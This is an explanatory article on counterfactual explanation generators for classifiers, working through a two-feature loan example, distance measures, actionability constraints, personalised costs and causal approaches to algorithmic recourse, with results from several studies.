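# Counterfactual explanation generators for classifiers: how they search, what they cost and how they compare

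## What a counterfactual generator is given and what it must return

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a person for an automated decision about them to go the other way. The decision usually comes from a classifier, a program trained on past examples to sort cases into classes. A bank, for instance, trains a classifier on the records of earlier borrowers and uses it to approve or refuse new applications. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of an applicant who is refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. A counterfactual generator is the algorithm that finds the £45,000 figure. It takes the classifier and one person's data, searches for changed versions of the data that the classifier would approve, and returns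 one or more of those it finds.

A counterfactual explanation describes how a decision depends on facts outside the model, such as a salary, without describing the classifier's internal workings. A modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, and Wachter and colleagues thought it extremely hard to convey them to a layperson in a way that helps the person reason about the outcome. The generator still needs some access to the classifier. Some generators only need to submit altered applications and read the scores. Others need the classifier's gradients, which show how changing each input would change the score, and several also need a sample of real applicants' data.

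### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues proposed three aims for an explanation, all centred on the person affected by the decision: to help them understand it, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better one next time. The £45,000 sentence can serve all three. From it, the applicant learns that income mattered and how large the shortfall was. If the applicant already earns £45,000, they can see that the bank has the wrong figure on file and contest the decision. If the £30,000 is correct, they know what income to aim for.

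When someone contests a decision, though, a counterfactual can show that the decision depended on a particular fact but can't show that it didn't. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. If it leaves race unchanged, the decision may still have depended on race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. The £45,000 sentence, for example, doesn't mention savings, but the bank may well have counted them.

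The legal motive for counterfactual explanations was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but recitals are not binding, and in 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that no binding right existed. They offered counterfactuals as something organisations could provide anyway, without exposing trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h) of the regulation. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that giving her only a formula would not be enough, and that the national court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That wording permits a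 counterfactual but does not require one. For lenders, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) adds a consumer's right to request a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023).

### A loan decision with two features

To illustrate what a generator has to do, suppose a bank looks at two features of each applicant, income (x₁) and savings (x₂). The bank has standardised each feature by subtracting its average over all applicants and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An income of 0 is therefore average, and an income of 1 is one standard deviation above average. If the average were £30,000 and the standard deviation £15,000, a move from 0 to 1 would be the rise to £45,000 in the example above.

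The classifier is

f(x) = σ(2x₁ + x₂ − 2), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends when the score exceeds the threshold θ = 0.5. A standard deviation of income counts for twice as much as a standard deviation of savings.

The applicant is at (0, 0), with average income and average savings. The sum inside the sigmoid is −2, so the score is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the bank refuses the loan. Since σ(t) is 0.5 only when t is 0, the decision boundary is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. The bank grants the loan to any applicant beyond that line.

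Real applicants cluster along the line x₂ = x₁, because people with higher incomes tend to have higher savings. The formula for f does not include this pattern, so a generator that receives only the classifier cannot take it into account.

### The terms, applied to this applicant

The applicant's current data, (0, 0), are the *factual*, written x. A *counterfactual*, written x′, is a changed version of x that the classifier would classify differently. One counterfactual is (1.1, 0), where the applicant earns 1.1 standard deviations more, has the same savings and scores 0.55.

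*Validity* is the minimum requirement that the classifier gives the returned point the wanted decision. A search can fail it by stopping too early. For example, it might return (0.9, 0), which scores 0.45, so an applicant who followed that advice exactly would be refused again.

Some valid points are much better than others. *Proximity* is closeness to the factual under a chosen distance. The points (1.1, 0) and (3, 0) both get the loan, but the second requires nearly three times the rise in income. *Sparsity* is how few features change. The point (1.1, 0) changes one feature, whereas (0.85, 0.4) changes two and takes a longer sentence to explain.

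*Plausibility* means that the counterfactual resembles real data. At (0.7, 0.7) the applicant would have somewhat higher income and correspondingly higher savings, like many people in the bank's data. At (0, 2.1) the applicant would have an average income and enormous savings. The classifier approves both points with the same score, about 0.52, but its training data may include no one like the second applicant, and scores are less reliable in regions without data.

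*Actionability* means that the person can make the proposed changes. If the bank also used age, a counterfactual that made the applicant ten years younger would be valid but useless, so age would be an *immutable feature*, one that the generator may not change. Some other features can change in only one direction. An example from the paper on *CARLA*, a software library for comparing generators (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), is holding a doctorate, which can go from false to true but not back.

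*Recourse* means changes that a person could actually make to obtain the wanted decision. For an applicant on a fixed public-sector salary, (1.1, 0) is still a correct counterfactual and helps explain the refusal, but it offers no recourse. People also need months or years to act on advice, and the explanation may no longer hold by then. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the case of a loan applicant who is two years older by the time she has made the changes and assumes that the bank's explanation still holds.

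### The problem a generator solves

Most of these requirements fit into one optimisation problem. In the form that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for generators that treat features as independent, with slightly different symbols, it reads:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in A(x), subject to f(x′) > θ.

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from the factual to the counterfactual, usually a distance. A(x) is the set of admissible points, which the applicant could reach by permitted changes. The condition f(x′) > θ enforces validity. The cost captures proximity, and also sparsity if it favours changes to few features. A(x) captures actionability. The formula does not include plausibility, so a generator designed to enforce it needs an addition, such as a further constraint, a penalty for unlikely points, or a restriction of the search to points that a model of the data can produce.

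Some generators reformulate this problem. Wachter and colleagues, for example, replaced the condition on f with a penalty for missing a target score, then used a gradient method to minimise the sum of this penalty and the distance from the original input.

We can find the loan applicant's counterfactual by hand. Suppose first that c is straight-line distance and that both features can change freely. The shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so for the boundary 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 it runs in the direction (2, 1). Points on that path have the form (2t, t). The path reaches the boundary when 4t + t = 2, so t = 0.4 and the nearest boundary point is (0.8, 0.4). Its distance from the applicant is √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.894.

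Now let c be the summed absolute change, |x₁′ − x₁| + |x₂′ − x₂|. A one-unit increase in either feature adds the same amount to c, but a unit of income adds 2 to the sum inside the sigmoid and a unit of savings adds only 1. Changing income alone therefore reaches the boundary with the smallest c, at (1, 0), where c is 1. At (0.8, 0.4), c is 1.2.

(Strictly speaking, neither point is valid. On the boundary the score equals 0.5 exactly, and the bank requires more than that, so a generator has to step slightly past the line. The difference can be as small as one likes, and the boundary points are easier to compare.)

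### Why one applicant can get several answers

The same applicant with the same classifier has now received two valid pieces of advice: raise both income and savings, or raise income alone. Every point beyond the boundary is a valid counterfactual, so there are infinitely many, and the classifier does not rank them. The ranking comes from the cost function, the admissible set and the generator's assumptions about the data.

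Two other answers are equally defensible. A generator that stays on the line where real applicants cluster crosses the boundary where 3x₁ = 2, at about (0.67, 0.67). If income must stay fixed, the generator can change only savings and reaches the boundary at (0, 2). The table lists the four boundary points, and its last column gives the gap between the two features, which is zero for an applicant in the middle of the cluster.

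| Boundary point | What picks it out | Straight-line distance | Summed absolute change | Features changed | Gap between income and savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | Smallest straight-line distance | 0.894 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | Smallest summed change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | Stays among real applicants | 0.943 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | Income may not change | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

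Choosing the plausible counterfactual, (0.67, 0.67), instead of (0.8, 0.4) lengthens the straight-line distance by only about 5 per cent and closes the gap to real applicants entirely. The increase is small in this example because the cluster of applicants happens to cross the boundary close to the nearest point. If the cluster had been farther away, it would have been harder to choose between a short move to a region with no applicants and a long move to the cluster.

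Fixing how change is measured and which changes are admissible doesn't always determine a single answer. If the bank weighted income and savings equally, so that the boundary ran along x₁ + x₂ = 2, every way of dividing a rise of 2 between the two features would have the same summed absolute change, and the generator's implementation would determine which one it returned. If a neural network replaced this formula, the boundary could bend, and a search that improves its answer step by step might stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues ran their search from several random starting points and kept the best result.

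The advice a loan applicant receives depends heavily on which generator the bank uses. Even if two banks have identical classifiers, one could tell an applicant to look for a better-paid job while the other tells the same applicant to build up savings as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues give this dependence as a main reason for comparing generators on the same data.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that several different counterfactuals may often help a person more than the single closest one, since the best advice depends on which facts the person can change and how likely each change is. For example, (1, 0) is most useful to an applicant who expects a promotion, while a pensioner about to sell a house would do better with (0, 2), even though both distances in the table rank it last.

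## Choosing the distance, the constraints and the target score

Before a generator can search for the refused applicant's counterfactual, the bank has to decide what counts as a small change, which changes the applicant may make and how high a score is enough. Wachter and colleagues thought the search algorithm mattered little by comparison. Any optimiser that could train their classifier found counterfactuals about equally well, whereas changing the distance measure led to quite different advice.

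### Ways of measuring a change

The simplest distance, l₀, counts the changed features regardless of how far each one moves, so a raise of £1 counts the same as a raise of £1 million. The l₁ distance, used in the loan example, adds up the absolute changes. It takes size into account but still tends to change few features, as when it led to raising only the applicant's income. The l₂ distance is the straight-line distance. It squares each change before adding, so one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total, and l₂ counterfactuals tend to adjust every feature a little. Wachter and colleagues preferred l₁ because people find advice about one or two features easier to understand.

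All of these except l₀ depend on the units. The bank in the loan example dealt with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, but a few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation enormously. Wachter and colleagues divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead. For feature k, this is the median distance of people's values from the median value:

MADₖ = medianⱼ |xⱼₖ − medianₗ(xₗₖ)|, and d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

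Suppose five applicants have savings of £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £90,000. The median is £3,000 and the distances from it are £2,000, £1,000, £0, £1,000 and £87,000, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £1,000. The standard deviation is about £35,000, almost entirely because of the applicant with £90,000. Their incomes are £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £40,000, with a MAD of £5,000 and a standard deviation of about £7,100. Under MAD scaling, £2,000 more in savings adds 2 to the distance and £2,000 more in income adds 0.4. Under standard-deviation scaling, the same changes add 0.06 and 0.28, so a generator would suggest higher savings for nearly every applicant.

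(MAD has a weakness of its own. If more than half of applicants share the same value, as with a yes/no feature that is true of one person in ten, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.)

Measuring changes in percentiles removes the need for units. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) measures a change to a feature by how far it moves a person through the population's ranking on that feature. Its maximum percentile shift is the largest such move in any feature. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020), which introduced the generator C-CHVAE, uses both this maximum and a total shift, the sum of the moves across features. Its hypothetical example is a 22-year-old without a degree who is refused credit. Advice to reduce card debt and build up savings shifts each feature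 by 20 percentiles, for a total of 40 and a maximum of 20. Advice to quadruple monthly income to $10,000 and hold fewer loans elsewhere shifts income by 55 percentiles and loans by 20, for a total of 75 and a maximum of 55.

If income and savings follow bell curves in the loan example, raising income alone to (1, 0) gives the smallest total shift, 34 percentiles. The smallest maximum shift is at (0.67, 0.67), where each feature moves 25 percentiles. This is also the plausible point, but only by coincidence, because minimising the maximum shift evens out the changes whether or not the features rise together in the data.

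The maximum shift is useful for audits. If reversing a decision requires a maximum shift of at least 0.25, the person must move some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on all ages and another without anyone under 35. For young adults, the median required shift was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

Plain percentile shifts do make moves near the top look too easy, because going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs the same as going from the 50th to the 55th. Ustun and colleagues therefore also proposed a logarithmic version, based on the share of people still above the applicant. The first move halves that share, from 10 to 5 per cent, and costs log 2, or 0.69. The second cuts it from 50 to 45 per cent and costs 0.11. (The printed formula has the fraction upside down, which would give every upward move a negative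 cost.)

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on records of law students. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict 0, which means an average grade. Students 1 and 2 started above average, so their counterfactuals describe worse records.

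The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search let it take any value. With the unscaled squared l₂ distance, it returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0, which don't correspond to either category. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions. So Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice per student, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. Race is white in all fifteen counterfactuals. The table shows GPA and then LSAT score.

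| Student (predicted score) | Original record | Unscaled squared l₂ | Squared l₂ scaled by standard deviation | l₁ scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.17) | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
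| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Under the unscaled distance, one point of GPA counts as much as one point on the LSAT, even though GPAs span a far smaller range. The search therefore changed mainly GPA and produced impossible values such as 8.4 and −1.6. Fixing race made this worse. When race could vary freely, the search gave the same two students GPAs of 2.9 and 3.5.

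Scaling by the standard deviation brought the GPAs back to normal and moved most of the change to the LSAT. The formula divides the squared difference by the standard deviation, not by its square, so it only partly corrects for range. The MAD-weighted l₁ left all five GPAs unchanged. Neither scaling made race a whole number when the search could vary it freely, so the separate runs were still necessary.

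For students 3 and 4, the counterfactual changes race to white as well as raising the LSAT score. The network's treatment of them therefore depended on race, since an unnecessary change of race would only have increased the distance. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students leave race unchanged. Dependence on race doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the law may accept a justification. To find systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis rather than explanations of individual decisions.

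They also tried the MAD-weighted l₁ on a medical database, with a similar network that estimated the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight variables. They limited every variable to its range in the training data. The answers were short. For example, one woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour insulin level were 154.3. Limits like these would have ruled out a GPA of 8.4, but they can't rule out unusual combinations, such as average income with enormous savings, if each value is within its range.

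### What may change, and in which direction

Ranges are one part of the admissible set A(x). *Counterfactual Training* (2026) distinguishes them from constraints on mutability, which determine whether a feature may change at all. The usual way to lock a feature is with a mask. In *RealAC* (2025), each person has a mask of ones and zeros marking the features that must stay fixed, and the generator restores their original values during the search.

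For features that can change in only one direction, *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) adds a penalty. For years of schooling, the penalty is zero if the value rises and grows as it falls. A penalty discourages a forbidden change but doesn't rule it out, so a generator that uses one should still check its output. When Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci compared generators on credit data, one that required a direction for every changeable feature did badly, and they suspected the directions were part of the reason.

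Sometimes the bank can make a feature changeable by redefining it. Ustun and colleagues found that some people had no recourse from a credit model because it used a flag for ever having defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a flag for a recent default, which clears with time. They also advise setting loose limits on feature ranges. Tight limits can make it look as if a person has no recourse when they do, whereas an unrealistic change allowed by loose limits will at least show up as a high value of the cost function.

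Categorical features cause a different problem. If the bank also records whether an applicant is salaried, self-employed or unemployed, it would normally use one-hot encoding, with a column for each category, so that a salaried applicant is (1, 0, 0). *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) points out that this is harmless when a classifier only reads the columns, but a counterfactual search also changes them. A naive search can return (0.6, 0.5, 0), or (1, 1, 0), an applicant who is both salaried and self-employed. Rounding to the largest column restores a real category but also changes the score, and can turn an approval back into a refusal. Distances need adjusting as well, because a switch of category alters two columns and so counts twice as much as a change to a yes/no feature.

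Separate runs, as in the law-school experiment, are exact, but their number grows quickly, and ten yes/no features would need 1,024 runs. The alternative is to add constraints that require every column to be 0 or 1 and each group of columns to sum to 1, as *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) does. For ordered categories such as education level, *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses a column for each level and forbids a 1 in any column that follows a 0. These constraints make the search a mixed-integer problem, which is hard in the worst case, though solvers often handle tabular data quickly.

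A shortcut in encoding features can seem to work with one classifier and fail with another. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) handles features that mix numbers and categories, such as months since the last missed payment, which can also hold special codes. According to *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024), the original implementation of the 2019 method used a continuous variable for the first value of purely categorical features. This seemed to work with logistic regression, but with neural networks it returned values other than 0 or 1.

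### Costs that differ from person to person

The distances so far treat a given change as equally hard for every applicant. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) argues that the difficulty depends on a person's social, economic and psychological circumstances. The simplest remedy is to multiply each feature's change by a personal weight. In the loan example with l₁, the best advice switches from (1, 0) to (0, 2) when an applicant finds a unit of income more than twice as hard to gain as a unit of savings.

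Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested such weights on people. In a pilot, 20 crowd workers compared pairs of counterfactuals for refused loans and chose the one with the smaller plain distance about 64 per cent of the time. Weights that the researchers had set for everyone did worse, at 36 per cent. (They used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so 64 per cent isn't how often plain distance is right in general.)

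In the main study, 41 people each made 25 such choices, which the researchers used to estimate each person's weights. In a second session, the participants preferred the counterfactual that suited their own weights to the one with the smaller plain distance 80.2 per cent of the time. They also had firm limits. For example, one said they would need a new job to raise their income by more than 20 per cent. A rule that applied the limits first and then the weights predicted 27 of 32 choices, but Choudhury and colleagues derived the rule from the same data. The participants were also only imagining a refusal.

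Twenty-five questions are a lot to ask of a loan applicant, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) used at most ten. Each was a choice among two to four options that the program picked to be as informative as possible. The paper's cost formula also lets one feature affect how hard another is to change, so a raise can be easier for a manager to get than for a junior employee. In tests with simulated users on an income dataset, the cost of following the resulting advice was about half that of following advice from the generator it extends, which assumed average preferences. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) also uses successive questions to narrow down a person's costs.

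Excluding the features that each person can't change makes it harder to find counterfactuals that are both valid and plausible. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, simulated loan applicants who could change some or all of four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. An exhaustive search that accepted only plausible counterfactuals found valid advice for 96 per cent of applicants when they could change all four features, 54 per cent with two and 22 per cent with one. A faster, learned generator still reached 99 per cent validity with two features, but fewer than half of its counterfactuals were plausible.

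When the simulated applicants only ranked the features by difficulty, the exhaustive search's result stayed at 96 per cent, but it gave between 39 and 49 per cent of them advice that involved a least-preferred feature. A bank that asks only for rankings therefore risks recommending a change to a feature that an applicant ranked last because changing it was impossible. Budde and colleagues conclude that the questions must distinguish hard changes from impossible ones.

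### How far past the boundary to aim

The closest valid counterfactual only just crosses the decision boundary. In the diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues set a target score of 0.5 and got 0.51. Setting a higher target adds a margin. If only the loan applicant's income changes, a target score of s requires an income 1 + ½ ln(s / (1 − s)) standard deviations above the average. With an average income of £30,000 and a standard deviation of £15,000, the applicant needs £45,000 to reach the boundary, about £48,000 for a score of 0.6, £55,400 for 0.8 and £61,500 for 0.9.

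An applicant who aims for £55,400 and reaches only £46,000 still receives the loan. A margin also gives some protection if the bank retrains its classifier. Ustun and colleagues suggest a "buffer" because people who follow a short list of changes may unknowingly alter other features that the model uses.

A margin can also leave people with no advice. Ustun and colleagues note that a model may offer recourse at a 50 per cent approval threshold but none at 80 per cent, and a generator that requires a high target score has the same effect. If the applicant's pay scale stops at £50,000 and their savings can't change, they can reach a target of 0.6 but not 0.8. A generator set to 0.8 would report that nothing can be done, although this applicant could get the loan with a salary of £46,000.

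## Deciding whether features are independent, correlated or causally linked

The loan advice so far has assumed that the applicant can change income and savings separately. But a raise may leave the applicant with more money to save, or with less if it comes with a job in an expensive city. Either change in savings would affect the score, so a generator that advises the applicant to earn more has to make an assumption about what happens to savings.

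Pawelczyk and colleagues sort generators into three classes by how they assume features are related. Independence-based methods assume that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. The gradient method of Wachter and colleagues and the method of Ustun and colleagues for linear classifiers are both in this class. Dependence-based methods use the patterns in a sample of real data. Most of them rely on a generative model, a model trained to produce points that resemble the data, though FACE uses real people's records directly. Causality-based methods use a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, or a full set of causal equations to work out how changing one feature affects the others.

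Dependence-based methods use only observational data, so they can capture that high earners tend to have high savings, but not why. The 2021 CARLA benchmark covers only independence-based and dependence-based methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues left out causality-based methods because these usually require the true causal graph, which is rarely available, but said they planned to add them later.

### Searching over features or over codes

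Pawelczyk and colleagues write the search problem in two ways. For independent features, it is the problem given earlier, restated as a search over changes:

minimise c(x, x′) over δₓ in A_d, where x′ = x + δₓ and f(x′) > θ.

For dependent features, it is:

minimise c(x, x′) over δ_z in A_k, where x′ = g(z + δ_z) and f(x′) > θ.

In the first version, the generator chooses a change δₓ to each of the d features. The second version assumes that a generative model g produces every data point x from a code z of k numbers, usually fewer than d, so that x = g(z). The generator changes the code, and g rebuilds all the features from it. Both versions use the same cost function and validity condition, but their searches can reach different points.

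In the loan example, applicants cluster along the line where savings equal income, so the simplest generative model is g(z) = (z, z), where a single code z sets both features. The applicant's code is 0, and the search stops just past z = 0.67, at the plausible point (0.67, 0.67). It can't return (1, 0), because no code produces that point.

(Real generators fit this formula only loosely. Most of them use part of a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data into codes and rebuild it, and FACE has no g at all.)

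### The same data under four causal stories

The point (0.67, 0.67) is good advice if the applicant brings about both changes. It becomes risky if the applicant raises only income and expects savings to follow, as they seem to do in the data. At least four causal stories could lie behind the same cluster of applicants:

| What links income and savings | Score if income rises by 0.67 | Score if income rises by 1 | Rise in income needed |
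|---|---|---|---|
| Income raises savings one for one | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Savings raise income one for one, for example by paying for training | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A common cause, such as family wealth, raises both | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Income lowers savings one for one, and family wealth raises both | 0.21 | 0.27 | 2 |

The last story is compatible with the data. Suppose each person's income roughly equals their family's wealth w, and their savings are 2w minus their income because parents give less help to children who earn more. Savings then also roughly equal w, so the records lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. But if one applicant earns more while w stays the same, that applicant's savings fall.

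According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, independence-based methods ignore correlations and so estimate costs "too optimistically". The table shows that these methods can also overestimate costs. The independence-based advice is to raise income by 1. If income raises savings, this is 1.5 times the increase the applicant needs, so the estimate is too pessimistic. If income lowers savings, the applicant needs twice the estimated increase, and following the advice gives a score of 0.27. If a common cause links the two features, the estimate is exactly right.

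In the paper's example, income depends on tenure, the time someone has spent in a job. If an applicant can get a raise only by staying for several more years, a cost that counts only the raise is too low. The claim is true in cases like this one, but not in general.

Dependence-based methods can also misjudge how much effort a change takes. In the first story, the changes at (0.67, 0.67) sum to 1.33, but the applicant only has to raise their income, and their savings rise as a result.

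### Working out what an action changes

To tell the four stories apart, we need a way to write down which feature determines which. A structural causal model does this with one equation for each feature:

xᵢ := fᵢ(the direct causes of xᵢ, uᵢ).

The symbol := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse. uᵢ stands for everything else that affects the feature, such as a person's thrift, and is not observed directly. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Most work on recourse assumes that the graph has no loops and that the background terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes like the family wealth in the table.

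In the first story, the equations are x₁ := u₁ for income and x₂ := x₁ + u₂ for savings. An action is an *intervention*, written do(x₁ := 0.67), which replaces the income equation with a fixed value and leaves the savings equation unchanged, so savings rise with income. In the second story, the equations are x₂ := u₂ and x₁ := x₂ + u₁, and the same intervention has no effect on savings. In both stories, people who already have an income of 0.67 have savings of about 0.67 on average, which is all a dependence-based method can learn from the data.

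Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, used such models to search for actions. Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank lends if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and people save 30 per cent of their salary, so that balance := 0.3 × salary + u. They predict the effect of a $10,000 raise with a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

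1. Abduction infers the background term from the person's record. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so u must be $2,500.
2. Action replaces the equation for salary with the new value, $85,000.
3. Prediction recomputes everything downstream. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The bank's sum is now $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000. A generator that treats salary and balance as independent would have returned a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

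If the background terms are additive in the equations, one formula covers the whole procedure. A feature that the person acts on changes by the chosen amount δᵢ, and any other feature changes by fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes). The background term cancels out, so the generator doesn't have to report it.

### Searching for the cheapest action

With this machinery, Karimi and colleagues changed what the generator searches for. Instead of the nearest approved point, it looks for the cheapest action whose predicted result is an approved point:

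minimise cost(a; x) over permitted actions a, subject to f(x(a)) > θ,

where x(a) is the result of the three steps. The cost counts only what the person does. In the salary example, the $10,000 raise costs about half as much as adding $5,000 to the balance, once each change is divided by the feature's range.

They also proved that making the changes in an ordinary counterfactual generally leads to the intended point only if the changed features have no effects on other features. Otherwise, the person must also keep the affected features from changing, and the usual cost formula leaves out that effort. In the fourth loan story, an applicant who raises income by 1 and keeps savings at 0 does get the loan, at a nominal cost of 1. But the raise lowers savings by 1, so the applicant must find an extra unit of savings to keep them at 0. In another of their examples, a rice-growing team moves its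 paddy uphill because of a counterfactual about elevation. If each 100 metres of elevation also lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit data with four features: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. Treating the features as independent produced the advice to wait six years. The causal model instead recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which it predicted would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, advice that assumed independence required on average 39 per cent more effort when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These results are only as reliable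 as the causal equations, which the researchers fitted to the data by linear regression. If smaller loans don't lead to shorter repayment periods, applicants who follow the causal advice may still be refused.

In this experiment, the applicant couldn't set the repayment period directly, but it could change when other features did. A mask that freezes every feature a person can't act on would prevent that. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish features that can't change at all, such as race, from features like a credit score, which nobody can choose directly but which can change in response to others. They also point out that replacing a feature's equation is sometimes the wrong way to represent an action. Someone who borrows from family to increase a bank balance presumably still saves part of their salary, so the borrowed money should be added to the equation's result.

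### When the equations are unknown

Banks don't have the true causal equations for their applicants. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without these equations, a generator can't in general guarantee recourse, however much data it has, unless the features it changes have no effects on other features.

The proof uses two models that differ only in how a background term u affects a third feature. The term is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. For some people, the feature equals u in the first model and K − u in the second. Since u and K − u have the same distribution, the two models predict the same results for every survey and every randomised experiment. But for an individual whose u is 0, the first model predicts that an action would bring the feature to 0, and the second predicts K. No experiment can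 settle which is right, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the action.

Two proposed methods aim to give reliable advice when the causal graph is known but the equations relating its features are not. The first uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that averages over many curves consistent with the data and measures how much they differ. The generator then requires the expected score to exceed 0.5 by a multiple of its standard deviation, so greater uncertainty produces a larger safety margin. The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who match the applicant on every feature that the action doesn't affect.

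The researchers compared these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. Because they had written the equations behind the simulation, they could check whether each piece of advice would have worked. Cost in the table is the size of the action, measured as straight-line distance after scaling each feature by its range.

| How the generator predicts effects | Valid, linear classifier | Valid, neural network | Valid, random forest | Cost, linear classifier |
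|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Linear regression | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Kernel regression, a more flexible fit | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

With the linear classifier, advice based on linear regression failed four times out of five, even though following it took almost as much effort as following the correct advice. A generator that relies on a single fitted equation places its target right on the boundary, so even a slight overestimate of the downstream effects leaves the applicant just short. The Gaussian-process method avoided this but required about 17 per cent more effort than linear regression. Averaging over similar people required the most effort, since the advice has to suit a whole group. It beat the other methods in a separate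 three-feature test where the background terms didn't simply add to the equations, reaching 100 per cent validity, against 95 for Gaussian processes and 70 for kernel regression.

### When the graph is unknown too

All of these methods take the arrows in the causal graph as given. But data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points, as with income and savings in the first two loan stories. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, looked for advice that works under every graph that fits the data equally well. In their mortgage example, either savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly more demanding action that sets both features succeeds under both.

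The loan example is similar. The smallest change that works is to raise income by 0.67 if income raises savings, or to raise savings by 0.67 if savings raise income. Each fails in the other case, with scores of 0.34 and 0.21. The smallest change that works in both cases is to raise income by 1, which is also the advice you get by assuming the features are independent. Someone who doubts every causal model might therefore do reasonably well by treating the features as independent, as long as higher income doesn't reduce savings.

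A generator finds actions for fewer people when it has to satisfy more graphs. In one test, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 20 features and 20 candidate graphs. When they required each action to work under every graph, the generator found actions for 341 people, and 251 of those actions worked under the true equations. When they required success under only 80 per cent of the graphs, it found actions for 436 people, but only 184 worked. The relaxed rule let an action fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. All 436 actions passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so a bank relying on that check would not have detected the failures.

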